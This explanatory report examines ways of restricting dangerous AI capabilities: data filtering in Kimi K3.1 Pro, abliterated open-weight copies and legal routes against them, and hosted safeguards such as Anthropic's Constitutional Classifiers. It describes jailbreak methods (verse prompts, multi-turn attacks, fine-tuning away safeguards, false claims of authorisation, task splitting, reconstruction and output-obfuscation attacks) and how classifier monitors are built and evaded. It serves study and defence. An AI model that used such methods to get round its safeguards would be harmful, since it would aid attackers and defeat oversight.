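In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, this time to limit its hacking ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents it as the company's most capable open-weight model. It is the same size as Kimi K3 and has roughly 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The company has since published the weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

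According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found cybersecurity material, including tasks that involved looking for software vulnerabilities, in two parts of its training programme. One was the text for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final shaping of the model. The other was the set of practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The company removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

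Moonshot then compared the result with a similar model trained without these measures. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the other model scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody had independently verified the results. Outside testing of such abilities is possible, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American government evaluation of the previous model in July.

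A drop of 9.5 percentage points would matter little to many attackers, but it doubled the share of problems that the model failed to solve, from 9.5% to 19.0%, and that could matter in a long attack. Suppose an intruder has to solve five such problems in a row, and the model's chance of solving each is independent of the others. The unfiltered model would succeed about 61% of the time (0.905⁵) and the filtered one about 35% (0.81⁵). If the intruder needs to break into only one of three possible targets, the chances are 99.9% and 99.3%, so the filter makes almost no difference. Real problems aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how much the effect depends on the kind of attack.

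The reliability of the gap also depends on the number of problems in the test. Both scores could come from a test of 21 problems, where the gap would be two problems, or from a test of 200, where it would be 19.

One likely reason for the modest drop is that the filtering came late. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it began with whatever K3 had learned about computer security, and filtering the later training data couldn't remove that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. Moonshot's experiment shows that a developer can slow the growth of a dangerous ability by leaving related material out of later training, but it did not involve building a model that never had the ability.

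K3.1 Pro still did better on the hacking test than K3. Moonshot had improved the model's general coding, and the model's score on the company's own test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. A model that gets better at reading code, running programs and correcting its own mistakes will probably get better at finding security flaws, even without training on that task.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Metro Libre, the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind the most advanced proprietary models in this field. A small reduction in cyber capability may be enough to meet that aim. But the leading proprietary models run behind filters and account checks, and a criminal who can't get past those controls can download K3.1 Pro. The model could therefore add to what that person can do even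 if it is less capable than the best proprietary models.

Both scores also come from models that no one has tampered with. To find out whether the restriction lasts, researchers would have to fine-tune K3.1 Pro on the missing material and count the training steps it needed to match the unfiltered version. K3.1 Pro already solves 81% of the problems, so an attacker would have much less to teach it than O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their models. The cost of the hardware may delay attackers more than the filtering does.

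### Knowledge with two uses

Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when developers can remove most of a scientific or technical field. Studies have found it less effective against general tendencies, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests, and against narrow scientific topics. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn to insult people from a few examples because it already has the language it needs, while learning virology requires far more facts than a few examples can supply.

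Even in biology, removing a field also removes knowledge that has legitimate uses. WMDP-Bio covers subjects such as viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Researchers use them to make vaccines and gene therapies. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in *unrelated* abilities, but a model that knows little about these subjects will be less useful to legitimate researchers. These researchers can put the relevant papers in the prompt, and an attacker can do the same.

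Offensive hacking is harder to separate from defensive security, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Moonshot said that open-weight models can help organisations inspect and secure their software, including older systems that get little attention. Removing enough training material to make K3.1 Pro bad at finding vulnerabilities would have made it bad at that work too. The model might also have written less secure code, since a programmer has to know what a vulnerability looks like to avoid creating one. Casper and colleagues consider separating offensive hacking from defensive security an unsolved problem for data filtering.

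A dangerous ability can also depend on facts that are harmless separately. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models combined information from different training documents to infer things that no single document stated. A filter that checks documents one at a time could let all of them through. The developer might not discover the problem until the end of a long training run, when fixing it could mean filtering the data again and retraining the model from scratch.

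## Can modified copies be recalled or outlawed?

Most people who want a model without its restrictions can wait for someone else to remove them and post a copy, which now happens within days of a popular model's release.

### How quickly stripped copies appear

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, released the second edition of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The researchers wrote just over 200 requests that someone planning an attack might make, and put each one to the models in three ways. The user either admitted to being a terrorist, presented the request as part of a clandestine operation, or claimed to be a safety researcher. Each model received a score out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on the more dangerous subjects. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*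 reports that a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 abliterated models in the test failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an abliterated copy of it scored about 3. Many unaltered models failed too, since 81 of the 134 models ranked fell short, but getting answers from them was much harder. A self-declared terrorist got a usable answer in just under 2% of attempts and a self-described researcher in 16.9%, so a person using an unaltered model needs a cover story and will still fail most of the time. Someone with an abliterated copy can state the real purpose and will usually get an answer.

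In 2024, abliterated versions of new models took more than 24 days on average to appear online. The average is now under three days, according to Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language account of reporting by WIRED. An abliterated version of one Alibaba model appeared in about a day. Part of the drop may be because researchers didn't describe the method publicly until partway through 2024, so anyone who wanted to abliterate a model released early that year had to wait.

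Programmers have since automated the work. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the head of the AI security company Alice says that what once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory now requires only internet access and a $400 laptop. That describes small models. CBS News gives the three-day figure for popular open-weight models, and the figure doesn't show how long the refusals of a model with trillions of weights would last.

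Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News. In late September, Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. That figure is higher mostly because it includes models stripped by other methods, and because one altered model often fills several repositories, in versions compressed for different computers. People who don't want to run a stripped model themselves can pay for a hosted one. The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes such services as easy to find with an ordinary web search.

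It is less clear how much harm the copies do. The benchmark tests whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether the user could carry it out. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist product built on a stripped model, a chatbot that a self-described Nazi sold for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. Tech Against Terrorism found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using such models.

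In *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's director, Hadley (2026), cites its separate list of more than 30 plots or attacks in which somebody used AI as an operational assistant. That list covers AI tools generally, so it doesn't show that attackers needed one with its safety restrictions removed.

### Why nobody can recall the copies

A set of model weights keeps working without anything more from its developer, whereas a Blu-ray player needs new discs and a streaming app needs new keys. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes weights as numbers in a common format that many interchangeable programs can run.

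Meta tried to recall a model in 2023. It had given the first version of Llama only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. Under American law, a site that receives a proper objection to a notice can restore the material unless the sender goes to court. In court, Meta would have had to show that it owned a copyright in the weights, and it is doubtful that it did.

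Governments also lose a means of control once a model can be downloaded. If officials decide that a model running on a company's servers is a security risk, they can press the company to withdraw access. Hadley observes that nobody can do this for a downloaded model, yet such models are released without comparable scrutiny. He wants developers to try to remove the safety restrictions from their own models before publishing them, and to report the results.

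### What hosts, cloud companies and payment firms can do

Nobody can delete every copy of a model stripped of its safety restrictions, but most users get or run such models through several kinds of company, which can make the models harder to find, run or sell.

Model libraries and app stores control how easily people find a copy. Tech Against Terrorism wants them to keep modified models that fail an independent test out of search results and recommendations, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants access. CBS News describes the proposal more strongly, as prohibiting stripped models from public repositories, but the group's own wording, quoted in The National, is narrower. At the launch of the benchmark's pilot in July, Tech Against Terrorism (2026) also said that it didn't want a ban on open models and that action should focus on distribution and evaluation.

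A rule based on test results would be harder to evade than one based on labels, because an uploader can easily drop "uncensored" from a model's name. Testing might also be affordable. Hadley told CBS News that his group could run the benchmark for $500. If that covers all 134 ranked models, each test costs less than $4, and testing 29,000 repositories at that rate would cost about $108,000. If it means $500 per model, the total would be $14.5 million. Larger models cost more to run, and new uploads would need testing every day, although the host could skip exact duplicates.

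An identity check would be less effective, because one verified user can download the model and post it on a site with no checks, just as one person with a working disc player can supply a film to everybody else. The check would still deter people who are only curious and give the police a record of those who complied.

Hugging Face objects to these proposals. Yacine Jernite, who leads its work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that the company already moderates what it hosts and that some of the recommendations are incompatible with open research. He also argued that an abliterated model isn't necessarily harmful, since refusals can block useful work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misidentified the work as an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models.

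That is a good argument for having open-weight models available. It is a weaker argument for leaving stripped ones in search results, because Jernite's account doesn't suggest that anyone had abliterated the Chinese models. A security team could also pass an identity check fairly easily.

Cloud companies matter more as models grow. At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people who wanted a stripped version of K3 would have to rent hardware or use someone else's service.

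Hadley therefore wants inference providers, the companies that run models for paying customers, to investigate customers who use stripped models at scale. A provider that offers models from its own catalogue knows which ones it is running. A company that rents out only the computers usually doesn't inspect the files its customers load, so it would have to monitor those customers more closely. Hadley concedes that an operator could move to a permissive country and serve anyone with an account. He calls the size of the largest models "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property".

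Payment firms can act only against people who charge, and most models stripped of their safety restrictions are free. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share modified image generators, lost its card processor because of the explicit material on the site. That month it also banned models made to imitate real people. Card companies can put the same pressure on the owner of a hosted chatbot, though the owner may switch to cryptocurrency.

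### Laws against breaking copy protection

Film companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s and asked governments for help. In 1996 negotiators at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty. Article 11 requires countries to provide adequate legal protection against circumventing effective technological measures. It applies only to measures that authors use in exercising their copyright and that restrict acts neither the author nor the law permits. A country can therefore comply without protecting a lock that serves some other purpose, such as keeping people from learning how to make poison.

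The United States carried out this duty in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 of the Act distinguishes between getting past a measure and supplying the tools to do it:

| What the measure does | Getting past it | Supplying tools to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls access to a copyrighted work, as encryption does on a film | Illegal | Illegal |
| Protects a copyright owner's rights, for example by preventing copying | Not covered by section 1201 | Illegal |

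Congress did not ban the act of bypassing copy controls, because some copying is lawful and ordinary copyright law already deals with the rest. Its ban on circumvention tools covers a product if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if somebody markets it for that purpose. Since most people can't break encryption themselves, a ban on tools would stop nearly all of them if governments could enforce it.

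The film studios tested that ban in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*. In January 2000, eight studios sued people who had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, online. One defendant, Eric Corley, published the hacker magazine *2600*. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the defendants to take the program down while the case continued. Corley complied but maintained a list of links to other sites that offered it, nearly 500 by July.

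Kaplan ruled for the studios that August. The defendants had argued that the encryption on DVDs was too weak to count as an effective control. Kaplan held that a measure is effective under the law if it controls access in ordinary use, even if an expert can easily defeat it. He also barred Corley from knowingly linking to sites that carried DeCSS, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2001.

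Kaplan understood that his order wouldn't stop the program from spreading. He compared the program to a contagious disease, which keeps spreading after doctors have dealt with the first source. But he thought refusing an order for that reason would reward people for distributing a forbidden program as fast as possible.

In a separate California case, the body that licensed the DVD encryption claimed that posting DeCSS revealed a trade secret. A court lifted an order against one poster in 2004 because so many people had the information by then that it was no longer secret.

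The ban on tools worked better against businesses than against free software. The company 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software openly until courts ordered it to stop in 2004, and it closed within months. Free programs that did the same thing remained easy to find. A similar law for AI models would probably affect paid services more than free downloads.

### Do these laws protect a model's refusals?

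Section 1201 protects locks on copyrighted works, so a developer would first need a copyright in whatever the lock protected. Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights qualify. American copyright requires a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed that rule for a machine-made picture in 2025. People choose a model's training data and methods, but the training process sets the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning requests into answers.

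The best counterargument is that courts protect a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no person chose those digits one by one. Henderson and Lemley answer that software produces object code by translating source code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an original version of the weights.

A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But most developers collected that data from the web and don't own it, and American law protects a collection only if its selection or arrangement is creative. The claim would also be awkward for companies that answer authors' lawsuits by denying that their models contain copies of books.

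Copyright probably does protect the program that runs the weights, but this helps the developer very little because users can switch to a different program. The European Union gives database makers a separate right, so European courts might decide differently.

Even if a court recognised a copyright in weights, the refusals would still have to control access to them, and a person who has downloaded an open-weight model already has full access. They can copy the file, read every number in it and run it, because the refusals affect only the model's answers.

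Two American cases suggest that this would defeat a developer's claim. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer checked for approved ink cartridges before its software would work. An appeals court held that the check didn't control access to the software, because any owner could read the software straight from the printer's memory. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another court held that a program for keeping automated players out of the online game *World of Warcraft* controlled access to the live game world, but not to the game files on a customer's own disk.

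A company that offers a model only as a service has a stronger case, because its users never receive the weights. But it would still have to identify a copyrighted work that its filter protected, and the model's answers may not be copyrighted either. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the DMCA's anti-circumvention rules are unlikely to help developers.

Some model restrictions fit these laws better than others. A filter that stops a model from reproducing song lyrics protects somebody's copyright, so a tool built mainly to disable it might fall under the ban on supplying tools. That ban is much harder to apply to a program that removes refusals in general, since hardly any refusals concern copying. The weakness of refusal training wouldn't matter in either case, because under Kaplan's reasoning the law protects weak locks as well as strong ones.

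### What a licence can do

Most large developers' models come with a licence or policy that forbids harmful uses. If the weights had copyright protection, the developer could sue anyone who copied them outside the licence, including a stranger. Without copyright, the developer has only a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it.

People who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages must accept the terms first. But other people re-upload the models with the terms altered or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a third-party site that offered Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page. Someone who gets a copy without the terms has made no agreement with the developer.

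Even the original downloader's promise may not hold up in court, because some American courts won't let a contract recreate rights that copyright law withholds. For example, Google displayed song lyrics that the website Genius had transcribed but didn't own, and Genius sued it for breaking the site's terms of use. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because it was in effect an attempt to control copying. A different appeals court ruled the opposite way in 1996, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who make it, while copyright restricts everyone.

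This dispute mainly threatens terms that forbid copying a model or training a competitor on its answers. Terms against harassment or making weapons have little to do with copying, and Henderson and Lemley accept that courts may enforce some narrow terms of that kind. But in 2024 they knew of no developer that had asked a court to enforce one. Stable Diffusion's terms forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, and many people had broken that rule, but no private lawsuit had followed.

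When a developer used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, the company closed the developer's account without needing to go to court.

California has tried to give licence terms the force of law. Its AI Transparency Act requires the providers it covers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to make licensees keep the labelling system working. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the labels must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This could work against a company the provider can identify, but it is little use against someone who downloaded a copy anonymously, because the file keeps working after the licence ends.

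### The 2024 request for a research exemption

These laws and contracts do little to stop people who want a stripped model, but they can discourage people who study models to make them safer. Midjourney once warned in its terms that if a user's infringement cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money". Researchers were then testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted work, and Midjourney removed the sentence after they complained.

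Every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain users from Section 1201's ban on circumventing access controls. An exemption can't permit anyone to supply circumvention tools. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted it to cover research into other harmful outputs, because they feared that jailbreaking a model to test it might be illegal.

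The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. She accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the providers, which could close researchers' accounts or enforce their terms of service, and an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't change that. The evidence also hadn't shown that methods such as jailbreak prompts circumvented an access control.

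That reasoning suggests that much of researchers' work doesn't break this law, but it didn't protect them from losing their accounts. The next three-year round is due to end in October 2027.

### Banning the harm instead

Henderson and Lemley think legislatures should define the harmful uses of AI and ban those directly. Such a law doesn't depend on who owns the weights or what the user agreed to. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make fake nude pictures of real people, and he didn't need the models' developers to take part.

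The European Union's amended AI Act bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

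These laws work better against images than against advice. A fake nude picture usually does harm when other people see it, so a victim can complain and the police can examine the file. Someone who asks about explosives on a private computer, using a model with its safety restrictions removed, may leave no trace outside that computer. Planning an attack is already a crime, but investigators have to learn about the plan some other way.

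Britain's ban on models adapted to make child abuse imagery lets prosecutors charge a person for sharing such a model even if no one has used it yet. The ban is fairly easy to justify because these models have no ordinary use.

A law against all language models stripped of their restrictions would be harder to write. If a legislature wanted to permit models like the one Nous Research retrained to remove political censorship, it would have to define the forbidden copies by what they do in tests and decide who sets the tests.

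## Do restrictions hold better when the model stays on the developer's servers?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers has no published copies to recall. People still find jailbreaks for these models, often within minutes. But for a few subjects, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, some developers have added defences that delay skilled attackers for many hours.

### What the developer keeps

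A provider that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of the filters, logs and user accounts, and can fix a weakness for all users at once. The nearest parallel in copy protection is a streaming service, which can refuse to issue the next decryption key after a leak.

Logs and bans matter because attackers usually need many attempts to find a jailbreak. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. Somebody who can make 500 attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs 50 accounts to make the same 500 attempts.

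The Indian Express reports that monitoring led Anthropic to a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, who had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. By then, Claude had already done some work for them. According to the same article, monitoring is limited because companies have an enormous amount of traffic to watch and don't want to ban legitimate customers. Some people who find a jailbreak also keep it secret so that the company can't fix it, much as disc copiers kept stolen player keys to themselves.

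Fine-tuning services can give hosted models the same weakness as open weights, because customers can train away the safeguards. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used commercial fine-tuning services to remove the safeguards from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, at an average cost of about $50 per job. Unlike with open weights, the provider can delete the altered model, which never leaves its servers.

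### Poems and long conversations

Researchers keep finding simple ways past refusal training. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put forbidden requests to 25 models in verse. Poems that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average, and more than 90% of the time against some providers' models. When the researchers used a standard prompt to turn ordinary requests into poetry, about 43% succeeded, far more than in prose. (The Indian Express, writing later, gives the number of systems as 31.)

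The lower figure is probably the better measure of the weakness, because an author who writes poems by hand can polish each one. The models had learned to refuse requests that looked like the ones in their training, and a change of style was enough to make a request look different. Bisconti told The Indian Express that poetry was just one example and that nearly any style might work.

All those attacks used a single message. A user who meets a refusal can also rephrase the request, invent a reason for it or approach the subject gradually. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) measured how much this helps. They gave each of 15 closed models 2,006 single prompts, then made 6,986 attacks across all the models in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives the attack success rates for nine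 of the models.

| Model | Developer | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.2% | 11.2% |
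| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The other six, four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had rates between 12% and 16% in the longer conversations.

GPT-5.4 ranked near the top in the single-prompt test and Nova 2 Lite well down the list, but Nova 2 Lite did best in conversation, so the single-prompt results alone could mislead a company choosing a model. The Amazon models moved in the opposite direction from most of the others, possibly in part because the two tests don't seem to have used the same requests, but the reason isn't clear. The results for Grok are easier to interpret because the two versions differ in one setting. With reasoning on, the model works through a request before answering, and the success rate in conversation fell by half.

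Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and other controls of a finished product, so these figures mostly measure refusal training. They chose many of the prompts for their difficulty, and the subjects included profanity and specialised advice as well as violence. A rate of 24.7% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 would help a quarter of the people who asked it how to poison someone. The conversation tests also included only about 466 attacks per model, so the margin of error for GPT-5.4 is roughly 4 percentage points, and more if attacks within one conversation tended to succeed or fail together. The gap between Gemini and Claude is real, but the order of the models between 11% and 14% is unreliable.

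Cisco's researchers also got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). The article's headline gives success rates of up to 88%, but that probably isn't a rate for biological weapons, because it matches Grok's rate in the May study, which covered every subject. "Information about biological weapons" could also mean anything from textbook history to practical help, and only practical help would matter much.

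### What real attackers typed

In August 2026 Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of what criminals had typed, which gives evidence from real use rather than laboratory tests. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed their prompt histories and coding sessions online. The records came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and most of the models involved were closed.

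The attackers hardly needed conventional jailbreaks. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports the Talos team's finding that attackers usually just told the model they had permission, and it did what they asked. Many presented their work as authorised security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that some also divided a project among several sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful. Talos concluded that the guardrails "did not provide much protection" on any of the platforms.

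These logs are better evidence about real crime than any benchmark, but they are biased. They come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and probably contain little about hackers who tried a model and gave up when it refused. They can't show what share of criminal requests the models turned away.

The overlap between offensive and defensive hacking also complicates restrictions on hosted models. The security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. The Indian Express reports that the loophole was still open weeks after LayerX told Anthropic about it, and notes that closing it might also stop companies from testing their own networks. Some of what Talos recorded may therefore reflect a decision about whom to trust, rather than a failure to recognise hacking.

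A model can't verify a claim of permission from the words alone, but it can request evidence. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a blog post by Convective, a consultancy that sells AI systems, describes one model in the Talos logs that requested either a bug bounty programme's web page or a written agreement covering the test. In a bug bounty programme, a company invites people to look for flaws. An attacker could forge either document, so Convective recommends that the company running the application check permission in its own records, outside the conversation. OpenAI similarly vets users for its most advanced hacking tools.

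### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Questions about making a chemical weapon have fewer innocent explanations than questions about testing a network, so a provider can filter them more strictly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic built for this purpose. They were designed particularly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question and so effectively remove the model's restrictions. A jailbreak that works only now and then is of limited use to a novice trying to make a chemical weapon, who would need correct, detailed help at many stages and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

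Anthropic builds the filters in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filters should allow and what they should block. Explaining school chemistry is on the permitted list, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden one.
2. A version of Claude without refusal training writes thousands of questions covering both lists, with harmful and harmless answers.
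3. Other programs vary these examples. They translate and paraphrase them, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks and invent new attacks.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on the results, together with a large stock of harmless text, so that they learn to tell the two kinds apart.

The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one, because without it a filter might learn to block everything that mentions a chemical. The rules are plain text, so when a new threat or kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise them, generate new examples and retrain the filter.

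One of the two finished models, the input classifier, reads the user's request. The other, the output classifier, reads the answer as Claude produces it and estimates after each token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore read the answer as Claude produces it, without waiting for the filter to check all of it.

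To train the output classifier, Anthropic minimises

*L* = λ*L*_text + Σ_*t* *D*(*y*, *p*_*t*),

where *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*_*t* is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. The penalty *D*(*y*, *p*) = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] is small when the estimate is close to the truth and very large when the classifier is confident and wrong. *L*_text is the error in predicting the next token, which Anthropic includes to steady the training, and λ sets its weight. In use, one high estimate is enough to end an answer. Over the first three-quarters of training, the team therefore gradually replaces *p*_*t* with a mixture that gives more and more weight to the highest estimate so far.

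Each classifier catches some attacks that the other misses. An attacker might get a harmful answer past the output classifier by having Claude write it in a code, so the input classifier also learns to block requests to set up a code.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype of the filters by inviting 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by them. About 183 made a serious attempt. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the attackers spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

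An automatic grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would have given. None of the 113 reported jailbreaks produced answers to all ten questions with even half as much detail as that model's. One seemed to, but Anthropic then found a software error that had let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged the answer.

Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. A jailbreak that works on most questions is universal by the usual definition, and nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the normal detail. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because attackers gained points from very long answers or innocent-sounding versions of the questions.

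The prototype's larger problem was that it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that blocks nearly half of all requests will stop many attacks, but no company could sell a product that used it.

The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, which allows a rough estimate of how much protection the filters gave. If a project needed such answers at ten independent stages, and each had a 60% chance of success, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation as an illustration. It overstates the filters' protection if a partial answer is enough at some stages, or if an attacker can find the missing information in a library.

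For a second test, Anthropic built cheaper classifiers with a longer list of permitted subjects and rules that covered only chemical weapons. This time the attackers were programs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its public summary, gives the main results for 10,000 machine-made jailbreaks:

| Measure | Claude alone | With the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | 4.4% |
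| Refusals of ordinary traffic | baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | baseline | 23.7% higher |

The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance. The figure also makes the system look slightly better than it is, because the rules covered only one kind of weapon. When the team applied the improved method to the broader rules from the first test, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

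The 86% applies only to prompts that had already worked on a model without safeguards, so it isn't the general success rate of jailbreaks. On a sample of the human attackers' own prompts, Claude with refusal training alone gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and the two classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to only 16% of the same prompts, probably because the attackers had distorted their questions so much to get past the filters that the answers were no longer much use.

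### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a similar system for a week. The contest had eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours in total across more than 300,000 chats.

The filters held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four entrants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, and prompt injection.

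Two features of the contest helped the entrants. They learned at once from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who kept setting them off and fixed the weaknesses they found. But the entrants were volunteers competing for prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and they worked an average of 11 hours each. A government or a well-funded group could devote far more time and money.

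### The 2026 system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic then looked for attacks that the old filters still missed, and found two main classes. A reconstruction attack scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless text. An output obfuscation attack gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only when read with the question. The old system was vulnerable to both because its separate input and output classifiers never examined the question and answer together.

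These attacks get past the filter, but they also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in a difficult science exam correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49.0% under another. Guessing would score about 25%. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces the model's performance less.

The fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than the old pair but took 50% more computing to run. To reduce that, the researchers used two stages. A check that needs little computing screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first check can be oversensitive, because a false alarm there adds only a little computing and doesn't affect the user.

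In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a formula applied to Claude's own internal activity. Claude already produces this activity to answer, so reading it takes almost no extra computation. The team estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

The probe turns the activity at each token, ψ_*t*, into a score

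*z*_*t* = *W* · ψ_*t* + *b*,

where training sets the numbers *W* and *b*. A higher score means that the exchange looks more harmful. During training, the researchers average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word doesn't count as evidence of a weapons project.

Training the probe is awkward because each example has a single label for the whole exchange. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless sentences, and a simple method would teach the probe to be suspicious of those too. The researchers therefore multiply the error at each position by the weight

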